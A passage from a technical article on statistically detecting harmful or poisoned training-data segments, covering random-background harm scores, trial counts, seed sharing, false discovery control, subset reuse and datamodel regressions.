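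Calibration also uses up trusted data. In one of the 2018 experiments, the trusted set had 300 points and each device supplied 100, so a calibration trial left only 200 trusted points for measuring performance.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer has posts from 1,000 forum accounts, suspects that one account is harmful, and tests it with 15 background accounts and five trials.

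| Trial | Accuracy without the account (%) | Accuracy with the account (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1 | 82.3 | +1.8 |
| 2 | 85.0 | 84.4 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 83.2 | 81.1 | +2.1 |
| 4 | 84.7 | 85.0 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 83.5 | 81.7 | +1.8 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.9 | +1.2 |

The harm score is +1.2 percentage points. The five differences have a standard deviation of 1.02, so the standard error of their average is 1.02/√5, or about 0.45. Sharing the backgrounds nearly halved the standard error, which would have been about 0.84 if each model had used its own random background and the accuracies had varied as much as they do in the table.

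To set the threshold, the developer runs the same test on 20 legitimate accounts. Their harm scores average −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the threshold is −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2. The suspect account scores above this, so the developer rejects it.

The verdict is uncertain because, with only five trials, a 95% confidence interval for the harm score runs from about −0.1 to +2.5, which includes the threshold. The decision rule doesn't account for this uncertainty, so it would give the same verdict if all five differences had been exactly 1.2. A developer who had run only the fourth trial would have concluded that the account was slightly helpful.

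### What the harm score estimates

The test estimates the average effect of adding the segment to a random set of *b* others:

$$\theta_b(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(B) - P(B \cup S)\big]$$

Here *B* is equally likely to be any set of *b* segments from the other *K* − 1, and the average also covers the randomness of training. With 1,000 segments and *b* = 15, there are about 7 × 10³² possible backgrounds, which is too many to try. A few random draws still give an unbiased estimate of θ_b, meaning that it is correct on average. More trials make the estimate more precise but don't change the quantity being estimated.

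This kind of average is also used outside poisoning research. Kwon and Zou define the same quantity for single data points, with the opposite sign, as the average contribution of a point to all subsets of one fixed size. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) describes averages over random subsets as well established and mentions a similar quantity, the "average marginal effect" of Lin and others, which is the expected change when a point is added to a random subset. The user chooses how to draw the subsets.

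The test estimates a segment's effect in the full dataset only when *b* = *K* − 1, where the background contains every other segment. With a smaller *b*, it estimates the effect of adding the segment to a smaller dataset. In the averaging example from the previous section, a doctored sensor that reads 60 instead of 50 raises the squared error by only 0.0001 in a dataset of 1,000 sensors. With *b* = 15, the test estimates the sensor's effect when added to 15 honest ones, where it moves the prediction by 10/16, or 0.625, and raises the squared error by about 0.39. A harm score of 1.2 points therefore doesn't mean that the final model would gain 1.2 points without the segment, and a developer who wants to know the effect on the final model needs further evidence.

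The backgrounds may also contain poisoned segments. If 2% of all segments are poisoned, about 26% of random 15-segment backgrounds include at least one. The harm score averages over these backgrounds too, so it measures the harm a segment does among typical segments, some of which may be harmful themselves.

*b* is the number of segments in the background, not the number of data points. This distinction didn't matter for Baracaldo and colleagues, whose simulated devices all supplied equal amounts of data, but in a real dataset 15 accounts might contain 300 posts or 300,000. If the suspect account has as many posts as the whole background, it makes up half of the second model's training data, and its score is hard to compare with that of a small account. When segments vary widely in size, a developer could draw random segments until the background reaches a fixed number of data points, and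 calibrate with legitimate segments of about the suspect's size.

Baracaldo and colleagues don't derive their range of 10 to 20 segments. Their experiments don't test it either, because with ten or twelve devices the full dataset was about as small as a background. They may have chosen the range because they had seen the comparison work with that many segments, but they don't say so.

### Published code

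A developer who wants to use the test will probably have to program the sampling. *Detecting And Mitigating Poison Attacks Using Data Provenance* (Baracaldo-Angel, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an IBM patent application, describes the random backgrounds in nearly the same words as the 2018 paper, but its pseudocode is the 2017 algorithm with a threshold added. The pseudocode trains on the full untrusted dataset, makes one comparison per segment and deletes a rejected segment immediately.

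The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that IBM researchers started, includes a class named `ProvenanceDefense` in its *art.defences.detector.poison* module. The class takes the training data, the origin of each data point, optional trusted data, a performance measure and a threshold. The documentation lists no setting for background size, number of trials or calibration, so the class does not appear to implement the sampling step. The default threshold is 0.2. If it works like the threshold in the patent application, the class flags a segment only if it lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, which hardly any single segment could do in a dataset of a thousand segments. The module's `RONIDefense` class follows Nelson's thesis and calibrates by default, but it judges single data points rather than segments.

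It is safer to write a short loop that draws the random backgrounds, runs the ordinary training code twice for each one and stores both results than to run `ProvenanceDefense` repeatedly on random subsets. According to its documentation, `ProvenanceDefense` returns performance differences only for the sources it suspects, but the harm score is calculated from the differences in every trial, including the small and negative ones. Leaving those out would make harmless segments look harmful.

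## How large should the background be, and how many trials are needed?

Baracaldo and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 background segments and "several" trials. A smaller background makes the suspect's effect larger but also makes each trial noisier, so it may not help the developer. The averaging model from earlier is simple enough that we can calculate whether it does.

### An averaging model with limited data

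Suppose each segment contains *m* = 100 readings with a variance of 1, and the true value is 0. The model predicts the average of its training readings, and its score is the squared error of that prediction. Harmless segments have no bias, but the readings in the suspect segment average δ = 0.5, only half the standard deviation of a single reading.

A model trained on *b* honest segments predicts some number *X*, which averages 0 and has variance *v* = 1/(*bm*). Adding the suspect changes the prediction to *aX* + *c*, where *a* = *b*/(*b* + 1) and *c* = δ/(*b* + 1). The harm in one trial is the increase in squared error:

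$$(aX+c)^2 - X^2 = c^2 + 2acX - (1-a^2)X^2$$

The term *c*² is the damage from the suspect's bias. The last term is a benefit, because 100 extra readings dilute the background's own error. The middle term is luck. If the background happens to err upwards, the suspect's upward pull makes things worse, and if it errs downwards, the same pull corrects it. Over many backgrounds the luck averages out, and for normally distributed *X* the harm has

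$$\text{mean} = c^2 - (1-a^2)v, \qquad \text{variance} = 2(1-a^2)^2v^2 + 4a^2c^2v$$

With ten background segments, the harm score has a mean of 0.0019 and a standard deviation of 0.0026, so the mean is 0.72 standard deviations above zero. Averaging *T* trials divides the standard deviation by √*T*, so the mean is three standard errors above zero after (3/0.72)² trials, or about 18. With 1,000 background segments, the mean is only 0.073 standard deviations above zero. The developer then needs about 1,700 trials, each on roughly 100 times as much data, for a total of about 9,000 times the compute.

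For all but the smallest backgrounds, the mean falls as 1/*b*² and the standard deviation as 1/*b*^1.5. The number of trials needed therefore grows in proportion to *b*, and the total amount of training data grows as *b*².

A reasonable target is an expected score three standard errors above zero. If a developer rejects segments that score more than 1.64 standard errors above zero, a segment with no effect has a 5% chance of being rejected, and at the target this suspect would be caught about 91% of the time. With five trials and ten background segments, the expected score is only 1.6 standard errors above zero, and the developer would miss the suspect about half the time. "Several" trials are therefore too few here, but they are plenty for a cruder attack with δ = 2, where the expected harm in a single trial is more than three standard deviations above zero.

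In this model, a very small bias does no net harm, because the segment's extra readings help more than the bias hurts. The mean is positive only if δ² exceeds (2*b* + 1)/(*bm*), which is about 2/*m*. With 100 readings per segment, the bias must exceed about 0.14.

Real models may not follow these rates. Covert and colleagues fitted separate power laws to the mean and the variance of a data point's contribution. The same point often helped in one random training set and hurt in another, and the noise was largest in small sets. If the mean falls as 1/*b*^α and the variance as 1/*b*^β, the number of trials needed scales as *b*^(2α − β). The averaging model has α = 2 and β = 3. A small background reduces the number of trials needed when 2α > β, and a developer can check this by running some trials at two background sizes.

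### Sharing the background

If each model in a trial had its own random background instead of a shared one, the mean harm would stay the same, but the variance would be

$$2(1+a^4)v^2 + 4a^2c^2v$$

The table gives the number of trials that put the expected score three standard errors above zero in each case.

| Background segments | Mean harm | Standard deviation of one trial (shared background) | Trials, shared background | Trials, separate backgrounds |
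|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0019 | 0.0026 | 18 | 26 |
| 20 | 0.00052 | 0.0010 | 35 | 65 |
| 100 | 0.000023 | 0.000098 | 170 | 870 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000023 | 0.0000032 | 1,700 | 70,000 |

Using the same background for the runs with and without the suspect segment reduces the number of trials needed by about a third with ten segments. The reduction is almost 98% with 1,000, because the suspect's effect is tiny compared with the ordinary difference between two random backgrounds. Sharing the background has no drawback, so it is worth using at any size.

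### Sharing the random seed

In the averaging model, training on the same data always gives the same result. Training a neural network adds variance between runs, part of which cancels if both models in a trial use the same seed.

How much of the seed's effect cancels depends on how much of it is a constant offset, which raises or lowers the score by the same amount whatever the training data. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) separate this offset from the part that varies with the data, for a language model that they retrained on many subsets with the same seeds. They point out that the offset cancels when one compares subsets. The part that varies with the data remains, so the developer should pick a new seed for every trial.

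Deleting one example can change the rest of a training run even when the seed stays the same. If the training program refills the batches after the deletion, every later batch contains different examples. *LoRIF* avoided this in its leave-one-out validation, which used 50 paired seeds and 2,550 runs. It removed the example from its batch, which shrank from eight examples to seven, and left the other batches unchanged. It also switched off dropout (a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training) and used deterministic algorithms so that the hardware added no variation. The measured effects were good enough to compare two methods of predicting them. The average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.397 for *LoRIF*'s own method and 0.365 for an older one, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

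Adding a suspect segment to a background of ten others increases the training data by 10%, whereas adding a single example barely changes it. If both models make the same number of passes through their data, the model with the suspect also takes 10% more training steps, and the extra training may hide some of the harm. *LoRIF* mentions this problem in an experiment that removed up to a quarter of the training data. One solution is to spread the suspect's examples over the background's existing batches. This keeps the number of steps the same but makes each batch slightly larger, so a cautious developer might run the comparison both ways.

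### New backgrounds or more seeds?

With a budget for 20 trials, a developer could use 20 backgrounds once each, or four backgrounds with five seeds each. Let σ_B² be the variance between backgrounds and σ_ε² the variance between seeds on the same background. With *R* seeds per background and *N* trials in total, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{R\,\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{N}$$

This is smallest at *R* = 1, so a new background is always better than another seed on an old one.

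The size of the advantage depends on how noisy the training is. Vary and colleagues trained models on random halves of three datasets, with 20 to 40 seeds per half. The variance between seeds was typically 3.43 times the variance between halves for a small image classifier trained from scratch, but only 0.19 and 0.39 times for two language models that started from pre-trained weights. The lower ratios make sense, since pre-trained weights remove most of the randomness in the initial values. With a ratio of 3.43, using four backgrounds five times each instead of 20 backgrounds once each would nearly double the variance of the average. With a ratio of 0.19, it would more than quadruple it. These ratios are for the outputs of single models and could be quite different for differences between paired models, but *R* = 1 is best in either case.

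A second seed still helps identify where the noise comes from. Vary and colleagues estimate the training variance from as few as two seeds per subset and subtract it from the total variance. A developer could do the same with a few backgrounds before choosing *b*.

### Training variance that does not shrink

Noise from the background shrinks as the background grows, but training variance may not. Suppose each score in the averaging model has an additional random error with a standard deviation of 0.001, regardless of *b*. The number of trials needed then rises from 18 to 23 with ten background segments, from 170 to about 36,000 with 100, and from 1,700 to about 340 million with 1,000.

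Once training variance dominates, the number of trials needed grows as *b*⁴, where *b* is the background size. This is because the mean harm falls as 1/*b*² while the noise stays the same, and the number of trials needed depends on the square of the noise-to-harm ratio. The total amount of training data across all trials grows as *b*⁵.

Sharing seeds reduces the number of trials needed by a constant factor. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the developer needs a tenth as many trials. But under the fourth-power law, reducing the background from 100 segments to 56 has the same effect. Sharing seeds would change the law only if the correlation rose with *b*.

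The fourth power is specific to this model. With the slower decline that Covert and colleagues measured, the number of trials would mostly grow at a rate between *b*² and *b*³, which is still too fast for most developers to use large backgrounds.

### When is a background too small?

In the averaging model, the best background is a single segment, and three trials would be enough. That background may be too small for a neural network. An average of 100 readings is already a usable model, but a neural network trained on 100 examples may have learned almost nothing, in which case its accuracy will be close to chance with or without the suspect segment.

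Kwon and Zou have the best evidence on this trade-off, though for single data points. Their method, Beta Shapley, averages a point's effect over training subsets of all sizes, with two parameters that shift the weight towards small or large subsets. They flipped 10% of the labels in 15 datasets, trained logistic regression models, and used the scores to flag points as mislabelled. The table shows the average subset size, which follows from the definition of the weights, and the average F1 score, which combines the share of flagged points that were mislabelled with the share of mislabelled points that were flagged.

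| Weighting | Average subset size, as a share of the other points | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Subsets of one point only | almost 0% | 0.442 |
| Beta(16,1) | 6% | 0.458 |
| Beta(4,1) | 20% | 0.451 |
| Data Shapley (equal weight on every size) | 50% | 0.411 |
| Beta(1,4) | 80% | 0.259 |
| Beta(1,16) | 94% | 0.228 |
| Leave-one-out | 100% | 0.178 |

Subsets that were too large hurt the estimates much more than subsets that were too small. Even adding a point to just one other point worked almost as well as the best weighting, although Kwon and Zou report that training often failed with so little data. These results are for logistic regression, which has few parameters to fit, so I would not expect such small subsets to work as well for a large network.

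Kwon and Zou also identify noise that more trials can't remove. Large subsets of one dataset overlap heavily, so averaging over them doesn't average out that dataset's peculiarities. They prove that when the subset size *j* is small compared with √*n*, where *n* is the number of points in the dataset, the variance of the average effect over all possible subsets is about *j*²ζ/*n*. Here ζ measures how much any one other point changes the effect. In simulated datasets of 500 points, the signal-to-noise ratio generally fell as the subsets grew.

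The averaging model has the same limit. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 segments and the developer could try every possible background. The mean harm would be about 7.2 times the remaining standard deviation at *b* = 10, but only 0.73 times at *b* = 100. The trial counts given earlier for large backgrounds therefore assume a dataset with far more segments than the background. The remaining variation comes from the peculiarities of these 1,000 segments. It is part of the suspect's real effect if the developer will train on exactly these segments, but it is noise if the developer will keep collecting data from the same sources.

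### The case for equal weights

*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) instead gives every subset equal weight. Since most subsets of a large dataset contain about half of it, this amounts to using backgrounds of about half the data.

Wang and Jia's argument concerns the worst possible noise. They take two points whose average effects differ by at least τ at every subset size, and ask how much the performance scores would have to change to reverse the order of the two points. The safety margin is the size of the smallest such change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes over all subsets. For a dataset of ten points, the margin is τ for leave-one-out, 5.8τ for Data Shapley and 16τ for equal weights. They prove that equal weights have the largest margin among all weightings of this kind. An adversary does the most damage by altering the scores with the most weight, and equal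 weights give no score extra weight.

The proof is correct, but two of its assumptions fit the background test badly. The first is that noise is adversarial, which training noise is not, and Wang and Jia acknowledge the worst-case guarantee as a limitation. The second is that the difference is at least τ at every subset size. In practice the difference shrinks as the subset grows, which is the main reason for using small subsets. The margin grows exponentially with the number of points, but so does the number of subsets, so when spread evenly over all of them it is only τ/2 per subset.

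Their experiments show that training noise can make a ranking unreliable. They scored 20 photographs, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in their random seeds. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Data Shapley and 0.856 with equal weights. A developer using either of the first two methods would have picked mostly different photographs each time.

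A stable ranking isn't necessarily a correct one. When Wang and Jia used neural networks to look for mislabelled points in 13 datasets, equal weights had the best F1 score on six. Beta Shapley could be computed on nine of the datasets, and Beta(4,1), which favours small subsets, beat equal weights on six of those nine. The average scores across the nine were 0.44 for Data Shapley, 0.42 for Beta(4,1), 0.39 for equal weights, 0.38 for Beta(16,1) and 0.11 for leave-one-out. Favouring the smallest subsets had worked best with logistic regression but didn't here, perhaps because neural networks need more data to work at all. Neither paper supports testing a point against nearly the full dataset, but the choice between 6% and 50% of it seems to matter much less. For segments, that favours backgrounds near the small end of the range, because they take less compute.

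### Honest segments also have larger effects

In the averaging model, a segment whose readings average *d* has an expected harm of

$$\frac{1}{(b+1)^2}\left[d^2 - \frac{2b+1}{bm}\right]$$

Changing *b* rescales the harm of honest and dishonest segments by nearly the same factor. Small backgrounds and extra trials make the effects easier to measure, but they don't make a dishonest segment look any more different from an honest one.

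If honest segments differ only by the sampling error of 100 readings, their averages have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the suspect at 0.5 stands out. But if honest sensors also differ in calibration and location, the standard deviation might be 0.25. About 5% of them are then at least 0.5 away from the truth, and they do as much harm as the suspect at every background size. Running more trials doesn't remove this overlap, but a developer can measure it by calibrating on real legitimate segments.

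A small background is also less like the full dataset, and Kwon and Zou's results suggest that this may matter. Beta(16,1) was the best method for most tasks, but Data Shapley did slightly better when they deleted points from the full dataset one after another and retrained each time. They attribute this to the weight Data Shapley gives to large subsets.

A sensible choice is therefore the smallest background on which the model performs well above chance and its performance no longer varies wildly from one draw to the next. The developer can find this size by training on repeated random draws of 5, 10, 20 and 40 segments. For a simple classifier with large segments, it may well fall in the range that Baracaldo and colleagues suggest. For a language model trained from scratch on short forum histories, 20 accounts would be far too few.

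### Choosing the number of trials

Once *b* is fixed, a pilot run gives an estimate of *T*. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the differences in the pilot, and Δ the gap between the smallest harm worth catching and the threshold. The developer needs about

$$T \approx \left(\frac{3s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

trials. In the forum example from the previous section, the five differences had a standard deviation of 1.02 points and the threshold was 0.2. To catch accounts that cost 1.2 points or more, Δ is 1.0 and the formula gives ten trials. But five trials say little about a standard deviation. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 points, which corresponds to anything from four to 77 trials. Pooling the standard deviation over the pilot runs of several accounts gives a much better figure, provided that the accounts are similarly noisy.

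The average can also hide an unreliable effect. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) compare two suspect data points in *F-INE*. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points. Removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one training run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. With no other noise, a single trial is enough to see the first effect, but the second takes 81 trials to reach three standard errors. In a five-trial test, the second shows no effect 59% of the time.

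Which data point is worse depends on how the developer will train. A developer who trains once should remove the one with the steady effect, because removing it is certain to help, but one who trains many times and keeps the best model should remove the one with the erratic effect, because that makes the extra percentage point of accuracy possible. Storing the individual differences lets the developer distinguish steady effects from erratic ones.

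### False alarms over many segments

A fairly lax threshold is acceptable for testing one suspect segment, but it produces too many false alarms when a developer screens a whole dataset. At the 16% rate calculated earlier for Baracaldo and colleagues' threshold, 10,000 harmless segments would produce 1,600 false alarms. If 100 of them were harmful instead and the test caught 90, only about 5% of the flagged segments would be harmful.

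It helps to convert each score into a p-value, the probability that an honest segment would score at least as high. A threshold on the p-value then sets the chance of rejecting an honest segment. Panda and colleagues define the influence of data similarly, as how easily one can distinguish models trained with the data from models trained without it.

The simplest way to get p-values is to rank the suspect segment among legitimate segments given the same test. If *r* of *N* legitimate segments score at least as high, the p-value is (*r* + 1)/(*N* + 1). With the 20 calibration trials that Baracaldo and colleagues used, the p-value can't go below 1/21, or about 0.048. A cut-off at that level would produce almost 500 false alarms among 10,000 segments. Smaller p-values require more calibration trials or an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Such assumptions are least reliable in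 the extreme tail, where the developer needs them.

One strict approach is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of tests. With 10,000 segments, keeping the chance of even one false alarm below 5% means flagging a segment only if its p-value is below 0.000005, which corresponds to a score 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. Few developers need this much certainty, because losing a handful of good segments out of 10,000 does little damage.

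Controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the rejected segments, suits this problem better. In the standard procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, the developer chooses an acceptable rate *q*, such as 10%, and sorts the *N* p-values from smallest to largest. The developer then finds the largest *i* for which the *i*th p-value is at most *iq*/*N*, and rejects the first *i* segments. The cut-off becomes more lenient when many segments look bad. If the procedure rejects about 100 segments, the cut-off is near 0.001, so ranking against legitimate segments would take about 1,000 of them.

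Screening also takes more trials per segment than testing a single suspected segment. Suppose the scores of harmless segments vary only because of noise between trials, and the 100 harmful segments score three standard errors higher on average. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the developer finds only about 36 of the 100 and wrongly flags about four harmless segments. If the harmful segments score five standard errors higher, the developer finds about 97. Raising the gap from three to five standard errors takes (5/3)², or about 2.8, times as many trials.

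### Spending trials on the doubtful segments

A few trials are enough to show that most segments are probably harmless, so only the rest need more. Suppose that a harmful segment's average effect is 0.72 standard deviations of a single trial, as in the averaging model, and that honest segments are equally noisy but have no effect on average. Giving all 10,000 segments 50 trials each takes 500,000 trials. The developer could instead start with ten trials each and continue only with segments that score more than one standard error above zero. About 1,570 honest segments and 90 of the 100 harmful ones would continue. Giving each of these another 40 trials brings the total to about 166,000, a third as many as before. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the developer then rejects about 88 harmful segments and ten honest ones.

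The saving means missing about ten harmful segments, nearly all of them in the first stage. A lower threshold in that stage would keep more of them but also send more harmless segments to the second.

The final verdict should use only the 40 new trials. Segments passed the first ten trials partly by luck, so including those trials would make harmless segments look worse than they are. A similar bias arises when a developer keeps running trials on one suspect segment and stops as soon as its score crosses the threshold. With enough checks, the score of a harmless segment near the threshold will eventually cross it. The developer should decide before the first trial how often to check the score, and use a stricter threshold if there is more than one check.

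## Can the same training runs judge many segments?

Testing one suspect segment with 15 background segments and 20 trials requires training 40 small models. A developer with 10,000 segments and no particular suspect would need 400,000. Each model trains on 15 or 16 segments but is used to judge only one, so reusing models could save a lot of training. The table compares several ways of judging all 10,000 segments by the amount of training data each requires, in multiples of the full dataset.

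| Design | Models | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Separate paired tests | 400,000 | 620 |
| The same 20 backgrounds for every suspect | 200,020 | 320 |
| Random subsets of 15, each segment in about 20 of them | 13,300 | 20 |
| Random subsets of 15, each segment in about 57 of them | 38,000 | 57 |

### Using the same backgrounds for every suspect

The developer can draw 20 backgrounds once, train a model on each, and then train 20 more models for each suspect segment. This only halves the number of training runs, because every suspect segment still needs its own 20 models.

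Sharing backgrounds also correlates the errors of different segments. In the averaging model from the previous section, a background that errs upwards makes every segment with an upward bias look worse. With 15 background segments and a bias of 0.5, a chance error of one standard deviation over the 20 backgrounds changes the harm score by 38% of its expected value. This error would differ from segment to segment if each had its own backgrounds. When they share backgrounds, all the segments with a slight upward bias may cross the threshold together, so the number of false alarms varies much more from one screening to the next.

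### Random subsets without pairs

The method that Feldman and Zhang used to find influential training images gives up the pairs altogether, and it works the same way for segments:

1. Draw *t* random subsets of the data, all of the same size.
2. Train one model on each subset and measure its performance.
3. For each segment, average the performance of the models whose subsets lacked it.
4. Average the performance of the models whose subsets contained it.
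5. Subtract the second average from the first to get the harm score. (Feldman and Zhang subtract the other way round, so that a positive number means a helpful item.)

This works because the average of many differences equals the difference between the two averages, so the models with and without a segment don't have to come from the same background. A model trained on 15 segments counts towards the "with" average for those 15 and the "without" average for the other 9,985. For each segment to appear about 20 times, you need to train 10,000 × 20/15, or about 13,300 models.

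Sharing training runs adds noise because differences between backgrounds no longer cancel. In the forum example, the accuracies of the models trained with the suspect account had a standard deviation of 1.71 points, against 1.02 for the paired differences. The "without" average comes from over 13,000 models and adds almost no noise, so the standard error after 20 appearances is 1.71/√20, or 0.38 points, compared with 0.23 for 20 paired trials. To match the paired trials, each segment needs about 2.8 times as many appearances, which raises the total to about 38,000 models. That is still less than a tenth of the training needed for separate tests.

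If each subset is drawn independently at random, about 50 of the 10,000 segments will also appear fewer than ten times. The developer can prevent this by shuffling all the segments, cutting the list into groups of 15, and repeating this 20 times, so that each segment appears exactly 20 times. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, similarly assign each training example to a fixed number of random subsets. Their estimates got worse when they drew the subsets by independent coin flips, although those subsets were also denser, which may explain part of the difference.

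### The error bound

Feldman and Zhang prove a limit on the error. Let *p* be the fraction of the dataset in each subset, or one minus that fraction if this is smaller. For the chance that a model answers one test item correctly, the mean squared error of the estimated effect is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

The first two terms come from the limited number of models trained with and without the item. The third accounts for the chance that one of the two groups is far too small.

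For MNIST and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, they trained 4,000 models on random 70% subsets. With *p* = 0.3 and *t* = 4,000, the first two terms are 1/1,200 and 1/2,800 and the third is practically zero, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.035. The same 4,000 models give an estimate this precise for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100. Direct leave-one-out testing would need about 40 million trainings to reach the same precision, according to the formula given earlier.

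The bound is also pessimistic, because the proof uses half the models for each average, whereas the actual procedure draws on all the models for both. About 2,800 models then contain a given image and 1,200 lack it, which puts the standard deviation at 0.017 or less. When Feldman and Zhang ran the search for influential pairs of CIFAR-100 images twice, with 2,000 models each time, they found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other. Although the method needs comparatively little compute, the total is still large. Each of their 2,000 ImageNet models took 100 passes through the data at about half an hour per pass, so training them all would take a single machine with eight graphics processors more than eleven years.

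### Small subsets and reuse

The bound is best when each subset contains half the data, because equal numbers of models are then trained with and without each item. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes the choice of subset size as a compromise: subsets must be small enough that each item is often absent, yet large enough for the models to resemble the original one. When a subset contains only 15 of 10,000 segments, each segment is almost always absent, so the shortage is of models trained with it.

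In that case *p* is only 0.0015. With 13,300 models, *pt* is 20 and the standard deviation can be as high as 0.44, which is too large for a useful estimate of a probability. Reducing the bound to 0.035 again would take about 560,000 models. Small backgrounds therefore reduce the benefit of reuse, because each model covers fewer segments.

A harm score can be estimated much more precisely than these figures suggest. The bound allows for the noisiest possible measurement, a single answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. Accuracy over a whole trusted set varies far less between models, which is why the standard error in the forum example was only 0.38 points.

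A small subset also makes the effect larger. In the averaging model, the suspect with a bias of 0.5 needs about 33 appearances alongside 15 other segments before its expected score is three standard errors above zero. Alongside 100 others, it needs about 510. Each of the larger subsets covers six times as many segments, but judging all 10,000 still takes about 51,000 models instead of 21,000, and 15 times as much training data. Reusing training runs makes large subsets more attractive than they were in paired tests, but small subsets still require less training in the averaging model.

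### Adding a segment or replacing one

If all subsets contain 15 segments, those with the suspect contain 14 others and those without it contain 15. Comparing the two groups therefore measures the effect of replacing a random segment with the suspect, whereas the paired test measures the effect of adding the suspect to a complete background.

The score is then relative to the average segment. If every segment appears equally often, the 10,000 scores average exactly zero, even if nearly all the segments improve the model or nearly all damage it. Feldman and Zhang remove the mismatch in their proof by training half the models on subsets with one item fewer. They ignore it in practice, which is reasonable when a subset contains 35,000 images. If a subset contains only 15 segments, the developer should either train some models on 14 or treat the scores as a ranking.

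The developer can also solve the problem by including each segment independently with a fixed probability. The other segments then have the same distribution whether the suspect is present or absent, so the difference between the two averages estimates the effect of adding the suspect.

Data Banzhaf, which gives all subsets equal weight to protect the ranking against noise, uses this property with a probability of one half. Wang and Jia call the procedure maximum sample reuse, because every model contributes to the score of every data point. With *n* points, getting all the scores within ε of their true values with probability 1 − δ takes a number of models on the order of

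$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

Sampling separately for each point takes *n* times as many models as sharing them across points. With shared models, going from 10,000 points to 100,000 at δ = 0.05 adds only about 19% to the number of models, because the logarithm grows slowly.

A developer can reuse the same models to judge every segment whenever each segment is included with a fixed probability, because the argument about coin flips holds for any such probability. Wang and Jia's statement that equal weighting is the only scheme of its kind that allows this reuse is therefore too strong. For example, a developer could include each of the 10,000 segments with a probability of 0.0015, for an average of 15 per subset, and still use every model for every segment. The subsets would vary in size, with a standard deviation of about four segments, which adds some noise.

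The smaller probability matters because ε has to shrink with the effect. Suppose a segment's effect is inversely proportional to background size and the noise stays the same. Moving from backgrounds of 15 segments to 5,000 then reduces the effect by a factor of about 300, and reaching the required precision takes about 100,000 times as many appearances. Reusing each model 10,000 times doesn't make up for this, and each model also trains on about 300 times as much data.

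### Datamodels

Taking the difference between two averages ignores which other segments were in each subset. Suppose one account lowers accuracy by ten points whenever it appears. It shares its 20 subsets with about 280 other accounts, most of which appear with it only once. That one shared subset adds about half a point to a harmless account's harm score, enough to put it above the threshold of 0.2 in the forum example.

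A regression can correct for this, because it estimates the effects of all the segments together. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, predict how a model will perform from a list of the items in its training data. Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if item *i* is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. The prediction is

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

and the weight *w*ᵢ estimates how much item *i* adds to performance, so its harm score is −*w*ᵢ. In the example, the bad account is in all 20 subsets that did poorly and each of its neighbours is in only one or two, so the regression assigns the loss mainly to the bad account.

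Ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest squared prediction errors, is a poor way to fit this model. With 10,000 weights and 13,300 models, it would have roughly four times the variance of the simple averages, and with fewer models than segments it has no unique solution. Ilyas and colleagues therefore use the LASSO, which minimises

$$\sum_{j}\big(y_j - \hat{y}_j\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

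where *y*ⱼ is the measured performance of model *j*. The second sum penalises every nonzero weight and sets most of the small ones to exactly zero. The penalty made a large difference. Without it, a regression on 300,000 models predicted worse than a regression on 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty.

Ilyas and colleagues measured the margin by which a model preferred the correct class for a test image to the best wrong one. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs, they trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data. The regressions' predictions for new random halves had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins, averaged over 100 models per half. The regressions also predicted the effect of removing chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set, with a correlation of 0.96. On satellite photographs, using 75% subsets, that correlation was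 0.90. A sum of separate effects works surprisingly well for neural networks, and Ilyas and colleagues say they have little theoretical justification for it.

They also found that subset size affects which relationships the regression detects. Small subsets sometimes leave out a whole group of similar images, which reduces redundancy and lets the regression divide the group's effect among its members. Larger subsets are better at isolating the few images that an unusual test image depends on. A developer who suspects that several accounts carry the same poison should therefore prefer small subsets.

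This precision takes a lot of computation. Fast training code let Ilyas and colleagues train 40,000 models a day, each on half the data, on a machine with eight graphics processors, so 300,000 took the equivalent of about a week. They also trained 1.5 million models on 10% subsets. Most developers can't retrain a large language model thousands of times, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes datamodels as computationally demanding.

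### The average marginal effect

If only a few segments matter, a developer may need fewer models than there are segments. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimate the average marginal effect, the expected change in a chosen measure when a segment joins a random subset of the others. To draw each subset, they first choose an inclusion probability at random (from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% when training from scratch), then include each segment with that probability.

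They vary the probability because nobody knows in advance which subset size will reveal an effect. In one of their poisoned datasets, the attack still worked after they removed a random half of the training data. The choice of data affected the attack's success only in subsets containing about 10% to 50% of the training data.

A LASSO regression then estimates all the effects at once. Instead of ones and zeros, it uses 1/*p* for a source that is present and −1/(1 − *p*) for one that is absent, up to a constant factor, where *p* is now the inclusion probability of that subset. This scaling gives each probability equal weight in the average. If only *k* of *K* sources have a nonzero effect, the error after *M* models is at most proportional to

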